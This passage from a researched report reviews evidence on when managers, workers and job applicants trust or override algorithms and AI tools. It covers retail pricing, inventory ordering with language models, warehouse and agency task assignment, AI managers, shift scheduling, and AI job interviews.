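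Karlinsky Shichor then simulated what would happen if the models set all the prices. Expected profits were 5.3% higher than with the salespeople's prices, and 6.8% higher if the salespeople still priced the quotes for which the model seemed to lack important information. People did better than the models on uncommon products and unfamiliar clients. This finding is less certain than the result of the field experiment, because it comes from the simulation, which relied on an estimate of which prices clients would have accepted. But it fits the pattern at the car-parts retailer, where people also added most when the software had few similar cases to learn from.

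### Why managers override

Lee's participants trusted an algorithm to assign maintenance jobs about as much as they trusted a manager, but the car-parts merchants rejected most of a tool's recommendations on a task that was at least as mechanical. One difference is that Lee's participants had no answer of their own, whereas a merchant who has sold brake pads for years does. Logg and colleagues found that experts were especially likely to prefer their own judgment to an algorithm's advice. But people don't always override a tool because they distrust algorithms, and other motives call for different remedies.

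Sometimes a manager has information that the system lacks. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe an Alibaba warehouse where software recommended a box size for each order without accounting for goods that can be folded or squashed. Workers who used a smaller box than recommended were right to do so. This resembles Meehl's broken-leg exception, but foldable goods are common enough that it makes sense to add the missing information to the system. When Alibaba changed its recommendations for the orders that workers were most likely to repack, overrides fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

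Managers and workers may also pursue a goal that the system leaves out. Some of the same packers chose larger boxes than recommended, perhaps because they take less effort to pack. Such an override can be sensible for the worker but costly for the firm. More accurate software would not prevent it, but software that took the worker's effort into account might.

The clearest case of bias comes from the Spanish fashion chain Zara, where Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven clearance sales for *Believing in Analytics* (2023). Software recommended price cuts to maximise revenue, and country managers were free to ignore them. A pilot in 2008 had raised revenue by almost 6%, but after the full launch in 2010, managers ignored the recommendations too often. The researchers found no sign that the managers' incentives differed from the software's objective. The managers had kept using an old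 rule of thumb based on how many weeks the stock would take to run out.

That rule can lead managers to cut prices too far. Suppose a shop has 80 shirts left and could sell 60 at €15 or all 80 at €10. The higher price brings in €900 instead of €800 but leaves 20 shirts on the rack, where the manager can see them. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of rejecting the recommendation. Managers also rejected more recommendations when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers, by contrast, showed a weak tendency to rely more on the software when they were busy.

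Zara first changed the screen to show the revenue that managers' prices were bringing in, which had no significant effect on how often they followed the system. It then added a benchmark so that managers could tell whether that revenue was good. Together, the two changes raised the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. The algorithm stayed the same, so the managers' earlier distrust was partly due to what they could see and interpret. Interviews at Zalando also showed that some category managers distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it reached its prices.

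The size of an override may help show whether it reflects real information or habit. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four companies in which small adjustments to demand forecasts tended to reduce accuracy, while large ones tended to improve it. A planner who raises a forecast by 50% has probably heard some news, such as a supermarket's plan for a promotion, while one who raises it by 3% may just want to change something.

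Even occasional overrides can upset a series of linked decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that mixing a manager's habits with a system's advice can do worse than either alone. For example, a shop can safely keep little in stock if it follows a system that schedules small orders every two days, or it can keep a lot and have the manager order weekly. If the manager skips some of the system's small orders, the shop has neither frequent deliveries nor a large reserve. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) reports that, in practice, store managers repeatedly postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place others it had not.

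Recommendations can change how shops order even when managers keep control. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, compared shops in one chain with and without a recommendation system. The system led shops to reorder while they had more stock left.

### Language models and classical inventory methods

Language models can read a note about a delayed ship or infer from a product's name that it will sell better in summer, which classical ordering formulas can't do. This gives software some of the information that only managers used to have. Baek and colleagues tested whether this helps. They built 1,320 ordering problems, some from artificial data and others from sales at the fashion retailer H&M, and compared a classical formula, a language model and two combinations of them. In one combination, the language model was given the formula's order and could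 change it. In the other, the model forecast demand and delivery times, and the formula calculated the order.

Scores show profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock, so even a very good method falls short of 1. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken:

| Method | All problems | Stable demand | Rising demand | Unreliable deliveries |
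|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical formula | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.154 |
| Language model | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.353 |
| Model revises the formula's order | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.385 |
| Formula uses the model's forecast | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.218 |

The formula did best when demand was stable, because the model sometimes treated random variation as a trend. When demand was rising, the model detected the change sooner. The two differed most when deliveries were unreliable and a quarter of orders never arrived. The formula kept counting the missing goods as stock on its way and so ordered too little, while the model could often infer that they were lost. A manager might once have cited this kind of exception as a reason to override the system.

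The language model was weak at the calculation the café needed. When Baek and colleagues raised the critical fractile from 0.5 to 0.95, which makes running out much more costly than having goods left over, the model should have held far more stock. But the share of periods in which it had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, compared with a rise from 47% to 60% with the formula. A firm that lets a language model place orders directly may therefore get sensible forecasts but still lose money by balancing waste and empty shelves poorly.

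In a classroom experiment, people using either kind of software scored higher than the software did alone. The 69 participants played an ordering game based on three H&M products. Those who saw only the formula's recommendation scored 0.466, compared with 0.376 for the formula alone. Those who also saw the language model's recommendation and its written reasons scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model and formula without a person. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, did better with the model's help than either they or the software would have done alone.

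One possible reason for these gains, when the car-parts retailer saw losses, is that the game gave people more exceptions to catch than a mature spare part would. It included a blazer with seasonal demand and a product whose orders sometimes vanished. Participants made their largest corrections when demand jumped or when the model had failed to detect a lost order. They also decided on every order themselves. In a third version, the model placed the orders and people could only give it written guidance every four periods. The average score in that version was 0.464, slightly below what the model and formula achieved without human help.

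## Assigning tasks and shifts

Assigning tasks is usually as routine for a firm as ordering stock. But employees care how their employer treats them, so they can work more or less on the same assignment depending on who they think made it.

### Pick lists in an Alibaba warehouse

Warehouse pickers collect customers' orders from the shelves. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pickers at an Alibaba warehouse worked differently when they thought an algorithm was assigning their tasks. The 15-day field experiment took place in 2019 and involved 50 workers on hourly pay. Half of them scanned a barcode to get each list of about 20 items from a machine that seemed to assign the lists by algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who seemed to decide who received which one.

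That person was secretly following the same algorithm, according to WashU Olin Business School (2021), where one of the researchers taught. Both groups received equally difficult lists and read them on a handheld device. The measured quality of the assignments was therefore the same, as it was for the advice in Logg and colleagues' weight-guessing experiment.

The pickers found the algorithmic process fairer than assignment by a human distributor by about one standard deviation, a large difference, and they worked 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently under it. A picker who gets a hard list from a person may suspect that the distributor saves the easy ones for friends. The gain was larger among pickers who cared more about how difficult their lists were, which fits this explanation. McGill Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* describes this as a procedural justice effect,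 since the pickers believed in the process even though it gave them no better lists. Nagtegaal's public employees felt much the same about simple decisions.

The researchers warned in UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* that their sample of fifty workers was small. The fairness ratings came from 108 questionnaires, or about two per worker. But the gain lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different warehouse workers gave similar results. In online experiments, Americans who imagined being pickers also thought the algorithmic process was fairer.

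Comparing the two groups cannot show whether the algorithm made people faster or the distributor made them slower. Before the experiment, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table, so a person who seemed to have power over their workload was as new to them as the algorithm. A firm that replaces a pile of paper with an algorithm might therefore gain much less than 16%.

### Case files at a Peruvian agency

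*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the assignments themselves, whereas Bai and colleagues changed only who seemed to make them. It took place at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts handle cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. In the second half of 2023, an algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts, while managers assigned cases to another 39. The algorithm estimated how long each case would take and was designed to maximise the number completed while giving analysts similar workloads.

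About 40% of the 1,405 cases were complete by the end of the year. The researchers estimate that using the algorithm lowered the completion rate by five percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a loss is only suggestive. Judging by fines and appeals, they found no sign that either method led to better legal work.

Managers had tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, and the algorithm largely did not. Almost all of the estimated loss came from complex cases, where the completion rate fell by nearly ten points, compared with less than one point for simple cases. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to managers' private information about who writes well or copes with time pressure. But the managers may have done better partly because the algorithm was crude. The agency's records included analysts' years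 of experience, so a better algorithm could have copied at least some of the managers' matching. The algorithm also produced its lists before the agency had hired about a third of the analysts, so it could not take their strengths into account.

Sharing the work out evenly also brought no visible benefit. If unequal workloads had been holding analysts back, the algorithm should have done relatively well in teams where workloads varied most, but it did not. An assignment that looks fairer can still give a difficult case to someone who will struggle with it.

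### Working under an AI manager

In a survey of 488 people in the UK, 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice the share who disapproved of AI assistants or co-workers. In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) suspected that people who imagine an AI manager expect to mind it more than they would in practice, so they hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each either an algorithm or a researcher as a manager.

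The job was a 100-question personality test that took about 15 minutes. Workers knew that their manager would judge whether they had taken it seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on that judgment. Both kinds of manager used the same statistical checks for careless answers. The next day, 363 workers returned to hear the result, and the researchers deliberately told half of them the wrong result. So some conscientious workers heard that they had lost their bonus, though the researchers later explained the deception and paid them.

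Under the algorithm, 63.9% of workers took the test seriously, compared with 64.3% under the researcher. Motivation, perceived fairness and willingness to do similar work again did not differ significantly either. Conscientious workers found a wrong verdict unfair, but no more so when it came from an algorithm. There is also some evidence that the type of manager made no difference to effort. By the study's calculation, the result on seriousness was about 26 times more likely if the type of manager had no effect than if it had one.

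However, the relationship was very short, and the manager made only one decision. The survey and the experiment also involved different people in different countries, so the difference between their results does not prove that experience changes people's views.

For *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Bonnefon, Rahwan and four colleagues later built a more realistic workplace inside the video game Minecraft. They gave 382 experienced players three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, and a manager rated each player after every round. "Beginner" earned no bonus, "intermediate" earned 20 cents and "advanced" earned 50 cents. One AI manager followed rules that people had written about how quickly a worker should progress. The other had learned from crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos.

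| Manager | Ratings of "advanced" | Average bonus per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 31% | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 1% | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 1% | 11 cents | Both lower |

Workers under the rule-based AI earned about 40% less in bonuses, but felt as fairly treated and as motivated as those under human managers. When the other AI cut bonuses by 60%, workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated. The researchers could not tell whether people reacted to the size of the cut or to how that AI rated them.

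### Is tolerating low pay a sign of trust?

The rule-based AI reduced a worker's average total pay by only 4%, from about $8.67 to $8.34, because everyone also received a fixed fee of $7.80 for completing the experiment. Workers who accepted that loss might not accept losing 40% of their salary.

The workers also had no way of knowing that they were losing anything, because they could not talk to one another and never saw what a human manager would have paid. Before starting, 61% had described themselves as intermediate players, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88% of the time. It was not significantly more likely than human managers to rate people below their own assessment, but it rarely rated them above it, as the more generous human managers sometimes did. Many workers therefore missed out on a higher rating than they expected, rather than receiving one that was obviously unfair.

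Workers also reacted less strongly to ratings from the rule-based AI. Under a human manager, they found the process much fairer if their rating matched or beat their own assessment than if it fell short. Under the AI, this effect was less than half as strong. Workers felt less resentment about a low rating, but also less satisfaction with a high one. When human managers gave ratings with the AI's advice, the stronger reaction returned. The researchers suggest that people see less disrespect in a machine's decision because they do not think the machine intended any. They warn that employers could use this for "silent exploitation".

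Trusting a manager's ratings means believing they are good. Workers who aren't bothered by a low rating from an AI may trust it, or they may just not take a machine's opinion personally. They gave the rule-based AI and human managers equal fairness scores, which shows that they distrusted the AI no more than a human manager. A stronger test of trust would show workers the human managers' ratings and let them choose who rates the next round.

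Fairness appears to matter in longer-term work too. In the survey of Uber drivers in *Fair dealings with algorithms*, those who considered the app's matching and evaluation decisions fair were more satisfied with their jobs. The survey does not show which came first, since drivers who are happy for other reasons may judge the app more kindly.

### What an algorithmic manager suggests about a job

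Lee's experiment tested how the type of task affects trust in whoever makes the decision. The type of manager can also affect how people see the task. In five studies, *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2023) found that people think less of a job if an algorithm manages it.

In one study, 229 full-time employees rated how much status their job gave them, then rated it again while imagining that an algorithm had replaced their boss. The average rating fell from 5.1 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. In another, 802 people read about a remote data-management job that either they or a colleague had just accepted. The descriptions differed only in whether the manager was a person or an algorithm. Participants rated a colleague's job as less complex under an algorithm than under a person (4.4 compared with 5.0), and the difference was smaller for their own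 job. They also expected the jobs to carry less status under an algorithm.

The effect on expected status persisted when people actually worked for an algorithm. Jago and colleagues had 202 people invent names for a coffee shop, with written feedback and a score that could earn them a bonus. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, wrote all the feedback, but half of the participants believed their manager was a person. Those who thought it was an algorithm expected the company to see them as lower in status, and still did after receiving the feedback. Dong and colleagues found that having an algorithmic manager did not affect online workers' answers about fairness and motivation, but they did not ask about status, so the findings are compatible.

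Jago and colleagues' explanation is that people think algorithms can manage only simple work, so they take an algorithmic manager as a sign that the work is simple. Ratings of complexity and status were correlated, but the researchers accept that the causation could run the other way, with low status making a job seem simple. Algorithmic management did not always put job seekers off. In a further study that let participants look at real vacancies, 51% chose to see those with an algorithmic manager, perhaps out of curiosity.

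If the explanation is right, people's beliefs about which tasks suit software could be hard to correct. When a company puts software in charge of complex work, outsiders might think less of the work rather than more of the software. Alibaba's pickers may have had less standing to lose, since everyone already knew their task was simple.

### Who works on Saturday

Scheduling software can use past sales to forecast how many customers will visit a shop on Saturday, and so how many employees the shop needs. Suppose it needs six, and eight equally skilled people on the same wage could work. Any six of them would cover the shift at the same cost, so the forecast provides no reason to prefer one group over another. But some employees may have strong reasons not to work that Saturday, such as a lack of childcare, a two-hour journey or having worked the previous three Saturdays. Some of Lee's participants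 objected that the coffee shop's algorithm lacked this kind of information.

Shift assignments can affect workers' health. Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers’ schedules* describes a survey by the sociologists Schneider and Harknett. They estimated that a retail worker whose employer had cancelled a shift had a 65% chance of psychological distress, compared with 45% otherwise. They adjusted for other differences between workers and jobs, but the result is still a correlation. In *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, Farkas (2025) examined the records of nearly a million American employees and found that unpredictable hours are also common in small firms.

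In *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) examined 280 million shifts at 20 big American retail chains, the largest body of evidence on schedules in practice, to find which features of a schedule best predicted whether employees would leave. All the chains use software to create and track shifts. Those that gave staff two to three weeks' notice of their shifts lost about 5% of them each month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7% to 8%. Staff also tended to stay longer where managers approved more requests for changes. But the chain with the lowest turnover approved only two-thirds of requests, and at two chains scheduling had almost no connection with turnover.

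Employees' preferences also differed. Short rests between shifts and long runs of working days mattered most to part-time and newer staff. Full-time and longer-serving staff responded more to whether colleagues got better shifts or more notice. A firm can estimate these preferences from its own records, as Gallino and Apaolaza recommend, and software can then weigh them when assigning shifts. Turnover is an incomplete measure of schedule quality, though, because people who cannot afford to leave may stay despite a very bad schedule.

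Gallino and Apaolaza argue that only a store manager can know who is struggling to fit work around childcare and who would welcome extra hours. This claim may be too strong, since employees could enter such facts into an app. But people may not want their employer to keep a record of a family illness, and an app that treats every request alike will give time off for a concert the same weight as time off for a hospital visit.

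Managers also correct schedules for more ordinary reasons. One store manager, quoted in Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules*, used to type "new hire" in place of a name, hoping to fill the job before that week arrived. After hiring someone, the manager had to change the schedule again to fit that person's availability. Indeavor's *Workforce Analytics* cites a Harvard Business School study in which people had to correct AI-generated schedules on a massive scale, and attributes this to inaccurate data. Indeavor sells software to fix such data, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the "new hire" entries show how inaccurate data can make corrections necessary.

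Override logs are harder to interpret for shifts than for stock. A manager who takes a parent off the Saturday rota may be using private information, doing a friend a favour or both, and the log will look the same in each case. The colleague who has to work instead may see only favouritism, which Alibaba's pickers seem to have suspected when a person handed out their work.

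## Hiring

When a recruiter hires someone despite a poor test result, the employer cannot be sure, as with the Saturday rota, whether the recruiter knows something useful about the applicant or just likes them. Hiring provides better evidence, though, because a firm can count how long each new employee stays and sometimes how much work they do. By these measures, firms filling high-volume jobs have mostly hired better with tests or AI interviewers than with recruiters working alone. Public opinion still does not favour these tools. Lee's participants trusted a manager far more than an algorithm to choose applicants, and Gallup's respondents had hardly changed their minds about AI and hiring by 2026. Hiring probably has the widest gap between measured and perceived quality of any management decision that researchers have studied at scale.

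### Recruiters who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced the same online test for one kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compared it to data entry, grading standardized tests and call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm converted the answers into a score of green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

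Turnover was a constant problem for these firms. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training. Because the firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while adjusting for place and date. Those hired with the test stayed substantially longer. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, greens had stayed roughly 120 days on average, yellows 108 and reds 90.

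Even a useful test can miss facts that a recruiter knows, so overrides might have improved on it. Suppose two recruiters, Ana and Ben, see similar applicants and each have enough green applicants to fill every job. Ana picks a yellow applicant instead in one hire out of ten, and Ben in four out of ten. If both override the test only when they have private information, such as a strong reference from the applicant's last employer, each override replaces a green worker with someone likely to stay even longer. Ben's hires should then stay longer than Ana's on average. But if the overrides come from hunches or favouritism, each one replaces a worker who would stay about 120 days with one who would stay about 108. Ben makes three more of these swaps in every ten hires, so Ben's hires would leave about four days sooner than Ana's on average.

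Hoffman and colleagues used records from 445 recruiters to check whether overriding a hiring test led to better hires. Meehl had proposed much the same check on experts' claimed exceptions. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst. The researchers counted an override whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Recruiters with more overrides hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for the scores of the available applicants. Some of these overrides may have been right, but on average bias and mistakes outweighed whatever the recruiters knew.

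The researchers did not assign overrides at random, so other explanations are possible. Their data did not include job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants had all taken other jobs would look like one who had ignored the test. Some recruiters may also have chosen yellow applicants because that month's green applicants were visibly weak. The analysis reduces both problems without eliminating them. There is better evidence that recruiters were not trading shorter tenure for faster workers. At the firms that recorded output per hour, which accounted for about a quarter of the hires, more overrides were not associated with higher output.

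The result is weak evidence about senior or unusual jobs. Workers in the study did one task, alone, and their output was easy to count. A firm appointing a finance director has few comparable appointments to learn from, waits years to see how the director performs and cannot easily separate the director's contribution from everyone else's. It would therefore struggle to build the same kind of test, and a former colleague's private account may be the best evidence available. The recruiters in the study were also unlikely to supervise the people they hired, whereas a department head choosing a deputy knows what the team lacks.

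### An AI interviewer with human judges

Recruiters have traditionally used interviews to learn what test scores leave out about an applicant. Language models can now conduct those interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested an AI interviewer at PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European firms. PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applications to an interview with the AI, 13,557 to one with a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

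The AI interviewed applicants by telephone and told them at the start that it was an AI. It followed the same guide as the human recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed every interview, whether the AI or a person had conducted it, and decided whether to make an offer. The AI gathered information and people judged it, the reverse of the study in Meehl's book in which people rated the facts and an index combined them.

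The earlier version of the paper, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), gives the underlying rates, which amount to the following.

| Of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month after starting | 46 | 54 |

The 2026 version reports a 12% increase in offers. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of AI in recruitment, it also reports 18% increases in both job starts and one-month retention. These figures come from the 53,660 applications that PSG allocated directly to the AI or to a recruiter.

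AI interviews led to more hires from the same number of applicants, and the extra employees seem to have been at least as good as the rest. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of those interviewed by AI were still employed after a month, compared with 57% of those interviewed by a human. If recruiters had hired more people by lowering their standards, more of the new employees would normally have left early. Where client firms recorded productivity, it did not differ meaningfully between the two groups.

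Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. When dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the differences between applicants' interviews come from the recruiters. The AI covered at least ten of the 14 topics in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs, partly because they more often ended an interview early, for instance on learning that an applicant lived too far away. The aluminium retailer's pricing models also seem to have been useful because they were consistent.

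Another possible explanation is that recruiters were more generous to applicants they knew only from a recording. Recruiters who conducted an interview also evaluated it, but those who evaluated the AI's interviews had never spoken to the applicants. A trial in which recruiters evaluated their colleagues' interviews would separate this effect from the effect of the AI's questioning.

### What the recruiters expected

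After the experiment, 173 of the firm's recruiters predicted its results. Of these, 48% expected lower retention among people the AI had interviewed, and 13% expected higher. For job offers, 36% expected a lower rate and 15% a higher one, and 61% expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality. Most of the recruiters (133) had already evaluated interviews conducted by the AI, so inexperience does not explain their pessimism.

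The same workforce scored those interviews slightly higher than its own, with AI interviews averaging 2.01 on a three-point scale and human interviews 1.90 among applicants who came to a recruitment centre. Recruiters therefore judged the quality of AI interviewing differently when considering it in general than when scoring an interview they had just reviewed. Self-interest may have influenced their general view, since 68% expected AI to have a major effect on them personally and only 12% expected its effect to be positive. When making offers, recruiters relied less on the interview score and more on the language test after an AI interview than after one they had conducted themselves.

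### Failures and limits of the trial

The AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Applicants who answered a survey also found the AI interviews less natural. Although the AI reached people sooner, hiring took longer overall. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7 because of the wait for someone to review the interviews, and the whole process took 22 days instead of 19.

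The savings depend on wages. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview in the Philippines costs about $2.48 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03. At the top of that range, the firm would spend more on an AI interview than on a human one. Firms in countries with higher wages would save more, but the experiment covered only one recruitment company, one labour market and one family of jobs. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended. He says in Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

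### Interviews for technical jobs

Software jobs are a harder test, because recruiters without technical training can struggle to check applicants' claims. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the four researchers also worked, and reported them in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. The platform's AI conducts a 30- to 40-minute interview with a short coding task, then grades the applicant on each skill the job needs in a report for recruiters.

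The first experiment measured how much that report helped. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only half went to recruiters who could see the report. The other recruiters worked from the résumé and a keyword-based score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had chosen them. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. There were few finalists, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points.

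In the second experiment, the platform received 34,493 applications for a junior engineering post and required a random group of applicants to take the AI interview. The pass rate among finalists from this group was 20 percentage points higher than among other finalists, although the plausible range runs from 3 points lower to 43 points higher. About 75% of those invited to the AI interview never completed it, so the gain combines better information with a change in who remained. Completing the interview may be a sign of motivation. Five months later, 21% of candidates who had completed it and failed reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who had not completed it.

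The report helped partly by exposing exaggeration. About 21% of those who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill in which the AI then found no ability. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recorded interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's classifications. The platform's past records also show that such interviews help most with junior candidates. The researchers trained models on these records to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often a model ranked a candidate who passed above one who failed. Adding the AI report raised that figure from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

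This differs from the results at the car-parts retailer, where people improved on the software only when it had little sales history to use. A junior applicant also has little history, but an AI interviewer can ask for the missing facts. The experiments don't show that these facts lead to better employees. Both measured success by another person's judgment in an interview, and Aka and colleagues had no data on performance at work. If hiring managers share a prejudice, a report that helps recruiters please them could make that prejudice harder to notice.

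### When AI scores the answers

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, went further by having AI judge interviews as well. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. In the recorded (asynchronous) format, applicants submit audio or video answers to set questions without speaking to an interviewer. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 completed interviews.

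The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job a year later and how senior it was. Recruiters' scores shifted with the time of day, leaned towards their opinion of the first answer and were too close together to separate strong applicants from weak ones. The recruiters made mistakes in weighing the evidence, as clinicians did in the older research. But career success is an imperfect measure of talent because it depends on what other employers like, and some of them may use similar tools.

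The recorded format also drove applicants away. About 85% of applicants with no interview continued with their application, compared with roughly 68% of those invited to a live interview and 40% of those invited to a recorded one. The live-interview figure is uncertain because that group had only 94 people. The recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate vignette experiment, people expected more competitors in a recorded interview and thought the process was less fair. AI judgment cannot fully explain why applicants dropped out, because the researchers had assigned about half of the recorded interviews to human evaluators.

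A firm can therefore rank the remaining applicants better while losing good ones before the ranking starts. The AI's accuracy was measured only on people who had agreed to be recorded, so it does not show how the firm's final hires would compare with those from a live process.

### Why applicants object

In *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, Lavanchy and colleagues found that participants rated an algorithm-run process as less fair even when the outcome favoured them. Participants doubted that an algorithm would recognise what was distinctive about them, and were more comfortable with a person assisted by one. In Chinese experiments reviewed by Zhao and Wei, people also saw algorithmic personnel decisions as less transparent and procedurally less fair.

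Lee's participants also suspected that algorithms leave out whatever is hard to quantify. Newman and colleagues, in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), found the same belief in laboratory experiments and in a randomized experiment in a real organisation. If a system ignores everyone's reasons for career breaks, an applicant with a good reason gets no credit for it, even though all applicants are treated the same way.

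Whether the belief is correct depends on the system. It was largely right about the green, yellow and red test, which could not consider a story that its questions did not cover, and it was right about the keyword score at micro1. It was mostly wrong about PSG's interviews, because the AI asked about more topics than recruiters did and a person reviewed the answers. Applicants who have only experienced keyword filters have little reason to expect an AI interview to work this way.

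### Why people might still choose an AI interview

When PSG let applicants choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the scenario studies, because a fairness rating concerns one feature of a hiring process, while someone choosing an interview also considers how long it takes, what the other option is and who will make the decision.

Convenience probably explains much of the choice. Applicants could talk to the AI at any hour, often straight after receiving the invitation, whereas a recruiter had to find a free slot. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025), Jabarian calls this availability one of the main reasons for the result. Among people who applied remotely, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre. The second group had already made the journey, and a recruiter asked them in person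 which they preferred. Even among surveyed applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose it, so a person can dislike AI in general and still find it the easier option.

The figure may be somewhat inflated. The AI called applicants who did not choose in time, explained how it worked and asked them to decide. PSG added the call because most people had never spoken to an AI interviewer, but applicants already on the phone with the AI might have found it easiest to continue with it.

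PSG's applicants were also choosing only who asked the questions, because the AI told them that a human recruiter would make the decision. Lavanchy's participants objected most when an algorithm ran the process, and Nagtegaal's public employees accepted a manager who consulted one. PSG's applicants could not choose an AI that decided on its own, so their preference doesn't show whether they would have trusted it.

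Applicants may also have had no better alternative. A participant in a vignette experiment can imagine a thoughtful manager who reads the whole file, but the human option at PSG was a scripted conversation of 10 to 20 minutes with a recruiter who had many other applicants to see. Applicants whom PSG assigned to the AI had even less choice, since refusing meant giving up the application. They accepted 92% of job offers, compared with 94% after a human interview, but this is hard to interpret as trust because someone who needs work may accept an offer even if they disliked the hiring process. Most people left at micro1, where the interview was longer and applicants may have had other prospects.

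Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on both tests than those who chose a recruiter, with 3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in English and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills. Jabarian and Henkel did not establish why. People who are unsure of their English may find software less intimidating, or stronger applicants may expect to impress a person. In either case, employers that offer the choice should not treat it as neutral, because it sorts applicants by ability before anyone has judged them.

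### Bias as a reason for distrust and for trust

A system that learns from past hiring can learn past prejudice. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) describes the best-known case, in which Amazon abandoned a hiring tool after discovering that it penalized résumés containing the word "women's". The same article notes that human recruiters respond differently to identical résumés depending on the applicant's name or gender. An applicant who has heard mainly about Amazon's tool may prefer a person, while one who has experienced discrimination from recruiters may prefer the software.

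Audits have raised concerns beyond old training data. Zhao and Wei report that the UK's data-protection regulator found recruitment tools with filters for legally protected characteristics, and others that inferred applicants' ethnicity or gender. It gave the companies almost 300 recommendations. Overall selection rates can also conceal unequal treatment. For example, a system might select equal shares of men and women but send most of the women to worse-paid jobs. An audit of about 497,000 records from a public employment service found broad parity overall but disparities by salary, age and combinations of characteristics. The auditors could not tell how much of the disparity came from the software and how much from the people who used it.

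Some results favour AI. In PSG's survey, 3.3% of applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those with a human one. Only 14% of the applicants invited to the survey completed it, and these reports measure perceived fairness. Still, the result is evidence that concern about discrimination leads some applicants to distrust people, as it leads others to distrust algorithms.

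Avery and colleagues found that shortlists based on the AI's scores contained over ten percentage points more women than recruiters' shortlists, and over seven points more applicants from ethnic groups underrepresented in technology. The AI also predicted careers better than recruiters did, so there is no sign that it favored these applicants by ignoring ability. But it scored only completed interviews, and the recorded format had already discouraged more women than men. An employer that checks for bias only among scored applicants would miss those who had dropped out.

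## Performance feedback and requests that call for sympathy

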